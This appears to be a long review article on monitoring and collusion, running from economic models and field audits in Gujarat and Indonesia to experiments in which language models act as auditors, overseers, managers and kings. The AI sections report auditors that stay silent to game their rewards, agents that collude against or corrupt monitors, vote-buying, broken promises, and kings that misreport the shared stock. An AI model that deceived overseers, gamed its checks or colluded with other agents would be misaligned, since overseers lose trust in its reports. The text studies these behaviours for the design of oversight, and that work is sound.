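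Hurwicz offers several solutions. Some rules need no guardian. A car park, for example, can install spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Elections can help even if no official is honest by nature. The most important solution relies on "intervenors", Hurwicz's term for people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discipline the guardians below them. Hurwicz thinks such people exist, though they may be rare. But an intervenor is an overseer with no private interests, so this solution helps only a principal that can recognise one.

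According to *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021), Hurwicz also suggested arranging guardians in a circle, where B monitors A, C monitors B's monitoring, and A monitors C. Strulovici objects that this invites collusion, because everyone in the circle has some hold over their own monitor. The paper instead examines a chain, in which a new monitor checks each accusation made by the previous one. Every monitor can look, at a cost, or make an accusation without looking. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can also accept a bribe from the culprit to stay silent.

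Honest monitoring then requires rewards that keep growing along the chain. Suppose the original offender faces a fine of 10. The first monitor will take a bribe unless it earns at least 10 for reporting the offence, but that reward tempts it to accuse people without looking. If the next monitor exposes half of all false accusations, the fine for making one must be at least 20 to remove the temptation. The next monitor must then earn at least 20 for exposing a false accusation, the fine for its own false accusations must be at least 40, and so on.

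Strulovici proves that no one in a chain of monitors investigates honestly if rewards have any upper limit and investigations sometimes miss the truth. The proof assumes that nobody in the chain has ethical motives and that any two neighbours can strike a deal. It does not apply to a chain of AI checkers that ends with a person the principal has good reason to trust.

Rahman's own answer, published in 2012, needs no chain. A restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. A bonus for reporting a mismatch would lead Bob to report one without counting, and a flat wage would give him no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to be sure of his wage. Airport authorities do something similar when they superimpose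 images of bombs on inspectors' screens.

The same method works when the monitor watches a worker. Suppose checking costs the monitor 1 a day, and the owner secretly tells the worker to be idle on 10% of days. The owner pays the monitor 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting idleness. A monitor that always checks is always right and earns an average of 2 a day, or 1 after the cost of checking. A monitor that never checks also averages 1 a day, whether it always reports work and is right on 90% of days or always reports idleness and is right on 10%. Raising both payments slightly therefore makes checking the best choice.

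This arrangement has three weaknesses. The rarer the planted idleness, the more the owner must pay for detecting it. If the owner tells the worker to idle on 1% of days, the payment rises to 100. The owner also loses the work the worker would have done on those days, although Rahman notes that a harmless signal, such as different-coloured socks, could replace idleness. Most seriously, the worker can tell the monitor what its instructions were, which lets the monitor collect its pay without looking. Strulovici adds that the principal and the worker may collude against the monitor.

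A company could test an AI code reviewer this way by planting known bugs. It would have to keep the reviewer from learning where they are, which is difficult if the agent that wrote the code shares a forum with the reviewer. The planted bugs would also have to look like real ones, or the reviewer could learn to find only the planted ones.

### Should outsiders watch the worker or the overseer?

Another approach is to let outsiders inform the people who depend on the system. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models AI developers, regulators, users and commentators such as journalists, who all tend to copy the most successful behaviour in their own group. Developers choose whether to bear the cost of safety, and regulators whether to bear the cost of enforcing it. Commentators choose whether to investigate before making a recommendation, which users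 may follow or ignore.

In one version, the commentators investigate developers. If their reports are accurate, users avoid unsafe products, so developers make safe ones even without regulation. Regulators then stop making an effort because there are no unsafe products left to catch. In the other version, the commentators investigate regulators, and users adopt AI only if the regulator is doing its job. Regulators earn money from adoption, so they have a reason to enforce the rules. They lose that reason if enforcement costs more than adoption brings in. For instance, if the regulator's benefit is 4, a safe and well-regulated market is stable at an enforcement cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5.

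Both versions depend on what an investigation costs the commentators. An uninformed recommendation is wrong half the time in most of the team's calculations. If all users follow recommendations, an investigation is then worthwhile when its cost is less than half the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. At a cost of 5, that sum must exceed 10.

The model leaves out the main difficulty of the inspection game. It assumes that uninformed commentators are wrong equally often no matter how many developers are safe. But once nearly all products were safe, a commentator could call every product safe without looking and nearly always be right. The reward for investigating would then shrink as investigations made more products safe, much as the auditor's reward does.

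Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles in a single round. Each agent received the full list of payoffs and an instruction to maximise its own. Regulators made no effort when the commentators investigated developers, as the theory predicts. They still mostly made no effort when the commentators investigated them instead, a result the theory does not predict. One reason may be that the theory describes the behaviour groups settle into over time, while agents playing a single round cannot learn from experience which behaviour brings higher payoffs.

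### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested the inspection game by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small language model for programming. The *solver* received a programming task and either wrote a solution or abstained. The *auditor* read the solution and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Training made each copy more likely to repeat whatever had earned it points.

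The principal's value was scored on a separate scale. A correct answer that the auditor left alone was worth 1, a wrong answer that it caught 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected wrong answer −1. The points given to the solver and the auditor were meant only to raise this value. A program called the controller chose those points from eight possible sets. After each of 80 rounds of training, it measured the principal's value on other tasks and chose again.

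The team compared this system with three others. In the first, both models trained under a fixed default set of points. In the second, both trained under simple right-or-wrong points. In the third, only the solver trained, for twice as many steps. The table shows the share of all attempts at 200 unfamiliar tasks in which the solver submitted a wrong answer. This share was 61.9% before training. The figures for the controller's points are averages over its 80 choices.

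| | Solver's points for abstaining | Solver's points for an uncaught wrong answer | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.17 | 0.02 | 28.6% |
| Fixed default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Right-or-wrong | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |

The controller cut wrong answers by 52% compared with the best alternative, mainly because its solver learned when to abstain. When forced to answer everything, this solver failed on 86% of the tasks it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all tasks. On 400 tasks from another collection, LiveCodeBench, it answered 57% of tasks incorrectly, compared with 84% for the system with right-or-wrong points. But it abstained so often there that the principal's value was lower than with the untrained model.

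The default system behaved much as the theory predicts. Partway through training, its auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time. When the auditor was silent, the solver earned 0.1 whether it answered wrongly or abstained, so it lost nothing by guessing.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the auditor's silence by saying the solver had improved until checking was no longer worthwhile. That explanation is doubtful, because this solver was still wrong on 59.8% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks when training ended. The scoring rules suggest a simpler reason. The auditor gained 1 point for catching a bug and lost 1 for a false alarm, 2 for an unusable test and 0.15 for a test that missed a bug. It lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong answer. An auditor that often wrote bad tests would score best by writing none, however many mistakes the solver made.

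It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.26 to 0.28. Its solver did better by abstaining than by giving an uncaught wrong answer, unlike the solvers in the other three systems. A fixed set with the same average points might have worked as well. The team did not test that or a random rotation of the eight sets, and it trained each system only once.

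Another of their experiments shows that training does not always produce the behaviour that earns the most points. They trained a solver alone, giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. To maximise its expected points, a solver would attempt any task it had more than a 10% chance of solving. The trained solver abstained on 97.5% of the tasks, although the controller's solver solved 42% of them when forced to answer. Developers can therefore use equilibrium calculations to choose which point values to try, but they still have to check what the models learn from those values.

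Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but did not test, a safeguard in which a separate judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. The auditor loses points for each error that the judge finds in the sample. Like Rahman's planted faults, this makes silence risky. In the inspection game with the original payoffs, suppose the judge reviews 10% of the tasks that the auditor skips, and the auditor loses 50 for each violation found there. An auditor that skips a task with a violation then loses 5 on average and also forgoes the reward of 5, so violations fall from 20% to 10%. The safeguard works only if the auditor cannot predict which answers the judge will review, and the judge, whether a person or another AI system, actually examines them.

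## Field studies of human auditors and inspectors

Economists have tried randomly re-checking human auditors' work, together with changing who appoints and pays the auditors. The most detailed evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who reported on their pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

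The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But audits were priced so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

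Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
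- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of these factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

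The reform cut this rate of false reports by about 80% but did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules in the same year. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit. Incompetence would have affected a firm's reports under both sets of rules, so this comparison is strong evidence that the old reports served the firms' own interests.

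About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's pattern of enforcement probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The size of the drop is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

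### Which part of the reform mattered?

The trial cannot separate the effects of payment, assignment and re-checking, because factories in the reformed group got all three at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, a flat fee would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment.

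There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed factories relative to the others. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed then. Audit firms whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, which suggests that the prospect of a re-check matters even when the client still pays the auditor.

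The best evidence on auditor assignment comes from Italy, which in 2011 began replacing auditors appointed by mayors with auditors drawn at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, estimated the effect using differences in when municipalities switched. Budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, most of all where auditors had been at the greatest risk of capture by the mayor. The study isolates the effect of the power to appoint better than the Gujarat study does, although it was not a randomised trial. The gains were also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so a principal that replaces a familiar auditor with a random one may gain independence but lose useful knowledge.

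Choosing the auditor at random is also different from choosing at random whom to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment in Gujarat that doubled official inspections at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra ones at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half of the factories less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

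Gujarat changed its audit scheme in response to the 2013 trial, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random and bar them from having ties to the companies they audit. But the rules leave payment to government guidelines, so they don't guarantee that auditors will be paid from a separate fund, as they were under the Gujarat reform.

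### Audits and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment that tested whether audits work where corruption is common. It covered 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. Before construction began, Olken told a random selection of the villages that the central government would certainly audit their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

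Engineers estimated how much money went missing by digging samples from each finished road, working out the materials and labour it had required, and valuing them at local prices. They then compared the total with what the village said it had spent. The missing share of road spending was 27.7% without the promised audit and 19.2% with it. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points, and Olken settles on about 8. Because the government had fixed the audit rate in advance, its auditors, unlike the auditor in the inspection game, could not respond to better behaviour by checking less.

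The auditors' scores broadly agreed with those of the independent engineers, so the auditors were not simply selling their verdicts. But an inspection, though certain to happen, would not necessarily lead to punishment. The auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, mostly missing receipts or breaches of procedure that could not support a prosecution. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and therefore had more to lose from a bad report.

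Officials may also have switched to another way of benefiting from the project. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Hiring relatives could also have been an honest attempt to find reliable workers, though Olken thinks favouritism is more likely, given the evidence.

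Olken also tested oversight by villagers. In some villages, the research team sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. Theft of wages fell, while theft of materials did not. A worker who attends a meeting may recover his own pay, but better gravel benefits the whole village, so each villager gains by leaving others to check the materials.

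In other villages, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. These reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools handed them out, and not at all when neighbourhood heads did. The heads seem to have given the forms to people who supported the project, since the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing.

In their own *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) examined the same experiment and found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages with no audit but had no effect in audited ones. They argue that people put less effort into monitoring a project when they know a capable auditor will do it. If they are right, a principal that adds an official overseer may lose some of the checking that others were doing for free.

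### Anti-collusion measures for AI agents

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the measures that human institutions use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments of its own. The last column of the table adds the human feature that each measure mainly relies on.

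| Measure | Human example | Version for AI agents | Human feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans from bidding | Lost reward, fewer tools, exclusion | Fear of loss, lasting identity |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity or a bounty for reporting collusion | Awareness of wrongdoing, distrust of partners |
| Monitoring and auditing | Screening of bids, audits | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits | An auditor's career and reputation |
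| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new competitors | Limited messages, different models | Separate interests and judgement |
| Governance | Staff rotation, signed declarations | Rotation of overseers, separate teams, human power to shut agents down | Loyalty that takes time to form, legal liability |

The monitoring proposal includes AI overseers that watch other agents and can slow them down or call in a person. According to Idowu and colleagues, these overseers have "no stake in the primary reward". In an auction, for example, the overseer would gain nothing from either a high or a low winning price.

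In Gujarat, the auditors' fees did not depend on how much cloth a factory sold, but the auditors were still not independent, because the factory decided whether to hire them again. An AI overseer would be in a similar position if the agents' owners could choose which overseer to use, or if its operator earned a commission on every sale. Rewarding an overseer for detecting collusion also gives it a stake and encourages false accusations. A model can favor its own answers even without a reward.

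Idowu and colleagues warn that worker agents might corrupt AI monitors. They recommend that the team that trains agents to perform well should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. Designers therefore have to create and test the overseer's independence. They could test it much as Duflo and colleagues did, by varying what the overseer stands to gain or lose and having someone else re-check a random sample of its reports.

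### Do AI agents have the features these measures need?

A program that is still learning from rewards has something roughly like a fear of loss. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations from 2024 in which pricing programs were penalized for charging more than the market average, and collusion nearly disappeared as the penalty rose. A language model that has finished training may encounter a fine only as a line of text, which may not change its behavior. Taking away its tools still works, because the agent then cannot carry out the action.

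Giving an AI agent a lasting identity is harder. A developer could alter 1% of a banned model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and release it under a new name with a clean record. Penalising the company behind the agent avoids this problem, since a company has a legal identity and money to lose. But investigators would still have to decide whether the fault lay with the company that built the model, the one that adapted it or the one that ran it.

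Leniency for confessing works on people who know they are in a cartel and worry that a partner will confess first. The truck maker MAN revealed a European price cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. AI agents may arrive at high prices without any internal representation of an agreement, in which case they have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 scheme that doesn't require programs to know they are colluding, only to respond to payoffs. The operator promises to compensate the first program that cuts its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. Rewarding agents for reporting collusion carries a different risk, since they could take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward.

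An AI auditor has career incentives only if its operator records its accuracy and uses that record to decide whether to keep it in service. Even for people, career incentives are weak protection when clients control them, as the Gujarat auditors showed. But operators of AI systems can run checks that human institutions cannot match, such as logging every message and replaying an episode with some messages removed to see whether the agents still coordinate.

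Market design depends least on fear or reputation. Sealed bids weaken a cartel because any member can secretly undercut the others. This assumes that members have separate interests and may choose differently, as human bidders normally do. Agents that run on the same model may settle on the same price without communicating, so hiding their bids from one another would not help. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend using different models and cite a 2025 study in which greater variety and larger numbers of agents reduced collusion.

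Rotating staff prevents the loyalty that grows through repeated dealings, and Olken suggests it for auditors who might become easier to bribe over time. An AI overseer with no memory of earlier tasks does not need rotation for this purpose, and an operator can delete the notes of one that keeps them. But if the problem comes from training, replacing the overseer with another copy of the same model will not fix it. Bidders may also sign declarations that they have not consulted competitors, which work partly because a false declaration can lead to prosecution for perjury. An AI agent cannot face prosecution, so a person or company would have to sign on its behalf.

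## Experiments that put one AI agent in charge of others

An experimenter can give one AI agent power over others and then change a single feature of that power, such as whether the job pays or whether the others see its decisions. This is much harder with AI managers in real businesses. In four experiments from 2026, groups of language models shared a pool of tokens, money or fish, with one agent in charge. In all four, that agent also earned income from the pool, so it had an interest in the outcome from the start.

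### The Hierarchical Game

In the Hierarchical Game, which Seyedin and colleagues published in August 2026, five agents play for 20 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the five, so each token contributed returns 0.32 to every agent. An agent therefore ends the round with 13.6 more tokens if it keeps all 20 than if it contributes them. But if all five keep everything, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 it would have if all contributed everything.

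One of the five agents is the manager. It sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round it can spend up to 10 tokens on fines and up to 10 on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token it spends takes 3 from a worker or gives a worker 3. Spending 5 tokens on a fine takes 15 from the worker, which is more than the worker gained by withholding. The fine costs the manager 5, but if it leads the worker to contribute fully in just one later round, the manager's share rises by 6.4.

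A manager that cares only about its earnings therefore has some reason to punish, but its budget covers only two such fines a round. If all four workers withhold and the manager fines two at random, each worker loses 7.5 on average, less than the 13.6 it gained by withholding. Fines should therefore be better at maintaining cooperation than at restoring it once everyone defects. A purely self-interested manager would not impose a fine in the final round, because no later cooperation could repay it.

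The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. In most experiments, all five agents ran on the same model. An agent counted as cooperating in any round where it contributed anything, so a group could score 100% for cooperation without giving much. With no manager and no messages, the Claude groups scored 100% while contributing only half their tokens.

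### Did the manager or the messages raise cooperation?

Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the rise to the manager's power to punish. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and the groups with the 16% rate could not. A separate experiment let groups exchange messages without a manager.

| Cooperation rate | No manager, no messages | No manager, public and private messages | Manager and messages |
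|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Messages alone were enough for nearly all of Grok's improvement, and for Qwen it is unclear that a manager added anything.

Groups that mixed five of the six models give a fairer test, because their members could talk with or without a manager. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated in 99–100% of cases. Without one, the rate ranged from 80.5% to 99.5% and stayed steady only in the mix without Qwen. In mixes with both Qwen and Grok, the two drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. A single Qwen agent among four Claude agents kept contributing without a manager. A manager therefore seems to help most when a group has more than one member inclined to withhold contributions.

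Fines may not have produced this benefit. In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues put a permanent manager running on one model in charge of four workers running on another. These managers issued no fines or rewards, yet Qwen workers cooperated in 91–95% of cases and other workers in all of them. The workers may have cooperated because they could be fined, or because the manager's messages persuaded them. The manager's model also affected how much workers gave. Claude workers contributed 10 tokens a round under a Qwen manager and almost 20 under a Grok manager.

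The power to punish doesn't always raise contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting agents fine their peers did not increase cooperation, although such fines do among people.

All these figures are uncertain. Each setup in the Hierarchical Game ran only two to five times, and the team reports no estimates of variance. Two of its experiments included the same condition, with no manager and no messages, but their results differed widely. Gemini cooperated in 96% of cases in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek cooperated in 64% and 97%. If results for the same condition can differ by 40 percentage points, a gap of 10 or 20 points between two different conditions may not reflect a real effect.

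### Paying the manager

Agents elect the manager every five rounds. The current manager defends its record, all candidates make speeches, and any candidate can send private offers to individual voters. Each agent has one vote and may vote for itself.

In some games the manager also receives a salary of 5 tokens a round, or 25 over a term. This makes it profitable to buy votes. A candidate that votes for itself needs two more votes for a majority of the five. It could promise two voters a 5-token reward each, worth 15 tokens to the voter who receives it. Keeping both promises would cost 10 tokens, leaving the winner with 15 of the 25.

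The table shows how many private deal offers each model made per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round).

| | No salary | Salary of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The salary increased the number of models that made deals from two to five. When the job instead cost the manager 3 tokens a round, agents made fewer deals.

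But many of these offers may be harmless. In one message that Seyedin and colleagues class as a deal offer, a Claude agent asked for a vote and promised to reward agents that cooperate. A principal might welcome that promise. In another, a Qwen agent offered to contribute 10 tokens if its partner did the same, which has nothing to do with the manager's job. The researchers sorted the messages using pattern matching and a small language model, and have not yet checked the categories against human judgement. They acknowledge that an outsider can hardly tell whether a given deal is corruption or good management. A manager that spared its supporters from fines when they withheld tokens would be stronger evidence of corruption.

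Agents also honoured only 18% of the deals in which the team could trace both the vote and the promised reward. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. The agents had no way to enforce a deal. The reward was due only after the winner had the job, and a voter could not take back its vote if the reward never came. The manager faced another election five rounds later, but that was evidently not enough to make agents keep most deals.

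### Hidden fines and elections

The team also varied what agents could see of the manager's decisions. Under *public* punishment, everyone learns who was fined, how much and what reason the manager gave. Under *hidden* punishment, only the fined agent learns of the fine. Under *anonymous* punishment, the fined agent sees that it has lost tokens but not who took them or why, though it could still guess who did, since only the manager can impose fines.

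Seyedin and colleagues measured deception by comparing what agents said they would contribute with what they gave. Claude agents' deception rate was 0% under public punishment, 0.6% under hidden punishment and 2.0% under anonymous punishment. The corresponding rates for Grok agents were 0%, 2.6% and 4.3%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0% under public punishment to 2.4% under anonymous punishment. Gemini's rose from 4.2% to 11.3% when punishment was hidden, but only to 7.3% when it was anonymous. DeepSeek's rate stayed at 0% and Qwen's at about 21% in all three conditions.

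Most of these changes are small for an experiment with so few trials. A plausible reason for them is that a public fine warns all the workers, while a hidden one warns only the worker that pays it. Secrecy should also matter for the manager's conduct, since workers who cannot see the fines cannot tell whether the manager imposes them fairly, but the experiment measured only whether agents kept their promises about contributions.

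Elections almost never removed a manager. Single-model groups kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. In those four cases, the job passed back and forth between Grok and Claude. The team explains that opponents split their votes among several challengers, so the current manager won with the most votes.

This doesn't show that elections protect bad managers. The candidates were five copies of one model with the same instructions, so voters had little to choose between, and a test of elections would need candidates that differ. Most groups were also already cooperating almost fully.

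In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested elected leaders using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups of 8 or 20 agents shared a renewable resource for up to six cycles. The candidates were instructed to have dispositions ranging from *altruistic* (putting the group's reward first) to *competitive* (seeking a high reward for themselves and a low one for everyone else). Candidates proposed policies, the other agents voted, and each agent then decided privately how much to harvest. The leader could not fine agents or limit their harvests.

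Voters mostly chose candidates who favoured the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes. On average, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader and 35.5% longer than groups with a permanent leader. These averages don't show the large difference between permanent leaders. The table gives results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

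| Leader | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 |
| Permanent, prosocial (favours the group) | 5.8 |
| Elected | 4.5 |

Elections seem to help by keeping self-interested leaders out of office. A group that already had a good leader did better without elections. Part of the benefit may also come from who was in the group. Each group with elections included four candidates, one to three of whom were told to favour the group, while the groups without a leader had no such members. The candidates with those instructions would have harvested less even if they weren't elected.

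Leaders in this experiment could also misreport harvests, because only the leader saw how much each agent had harvested and it reported the figures to the group. When the instructions allowed agents to lie, GPT-4o groups with elected leaders survived 4.1 cycles instead of 4.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

### A boss or king who draws last

The Hierarchical Game gives its manager limited budgets. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examines what happens when an agent's power has fewer limits. In its simulation, SovSim, published in May 2026, four copies of one model share a stock worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. An agent can draw up to $30 a round in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the stock collapses and the game ends.

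An agent that draws *z* dollars in a round, after which *R* dollars remain in the stock, earns

payoff = *z*/3 + *R*/4.

An agent that draws another $3 earns $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of 25 cents. The other three agents lose 75 cents each. The stock stays full as long as the four agents together draw no more than $60.

Borah compared this game among equals with three unequal versions. In the first, three workers draw at the same time, and a *boss* sees what they took and draws last, with the same $30 limit. In the second, a *king* also draws last but can take everything that remains. In the third, the king first announces the size of the stock to the other agents, called peasants, who do not see the true figure.

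Five runs of each version gave these survival rates, meaning the share of runs in which the stock lasted all 12 rounds.

| | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
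| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the six OpenAI and Llama models in the main experiment, survival fell by an average of 53% with a boss, 77% with a king and 87% with a king who could misreport. Across all eleven models, the falls were 35%, 73% and 87%. Five runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because Borah set the randomness in the models' output to zero and some models played almost the same game each time. When Borah retested two models with higher randomness, their results changed little.

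The limit on the boss is a form of *prevention*, since it makes the largest draws impossible instead of punishing them. The limit mattered a great deal for some models. GPT-5 groups, for example, lasted all 12 rounds with a boss and 3.8 with a king. The boss still drew about $30 a round, while each worker drew about $9, which kept the total just under $60. Limiting the overseer's power can therefore preserve a shared resource without making the shares equal.

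A king that takes the whole stock early also reduces its own earnings. Suppose the peasants draw $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also draws $15, it earns $20 and the stock refills. If it takes the whole $75, it earns $25 but the game ends. A king that draws $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and takes everything in the twelfth earns $245. GPT-4o's kings came close to this plan, drawing modest amounts until the last round and then taking about $75. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about $73 in the first round, and their groups earned only $42 in total.

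The models could recognize the value of restraint. In separate tests, all six models in the main experiment chose the sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount to take in every question on that subject, yet its stock collapsed within a round or two once it had a king. The early collapses are therefore better evidence that overseers used their power short-sightedly than that they successfully enriched themselves.

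The kings' false reports are a clearer case of self-interest. Across the six models, kings misstated the size of the stock in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by giving too low a figure, which encourages peasants to draw less and leaves more for the king. The false reports did not shorten the game by a statistically detectable amount, but they shifted income from the peasants to the king. However, the instructions told both kings and peasants that the king's announcement did not have to match the true value.

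The king's instructions also give it the right to take everything. Nobody appoints the king to protect the stock, so it violates no duty by taking all of it. SovSim tests whether agents hold back when nothing stops them, which is only part of the problem of an overseer with a reason not to do its job.

### The human version

SovSim adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran on people and reported in *Bosses and Kings* (2011). They put 280 students into 70 groups of four, and each group played one round for money. Some groups drew from a shared stock of $120 under the payoff rule that Borah later used. In the others, each member started with $10 and could contribute to a fund that tripled in value. Both versions had the same possible payoffs.

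When agents drew from a shared stock, a boss made no detectable difference to how much the group preserved, but a king reduced it sharply. The peasants also took more when they knew a king would draw after them. A powerful overseer can therefore do harm both by taking too much and by giving others less reason to leave anything.

Kings took far more from a shared stock than from a fund that others had paid into. They took an average of only 63 cents from the fund, although peasants behaved much the same in both versions. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. Peasants chose to give the money in the fund, whereas the stock starts full and they can only reduce it. The Hierarchical Game resembles the fund, so its results might not carry over to a shared stock, even for people.

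Borah concludes that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human kings, because they drew $17.40 in the first round and the human kings drew $18.16. Borah appears to have misread the human figure. Cox and colleagues plot a king's decision as $30 minus the amount drawn, so their figure of −$18.16 means that the average king drew about $48, more than two thirds of the roughly $70 the peasants had left. On that reading, the closest match is Llama-3.3-70B, whose kings drew $60. The comparison is loose in any case, because the human kings had no later rounds to protect.

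### Agents that make their own rules

A designer can also let a group of agents govern itself instead of putting one agent in charge. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave five agents a lake to fish for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if it runs short and has no savings. Agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and any law with a majority takes effect automatically. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member.

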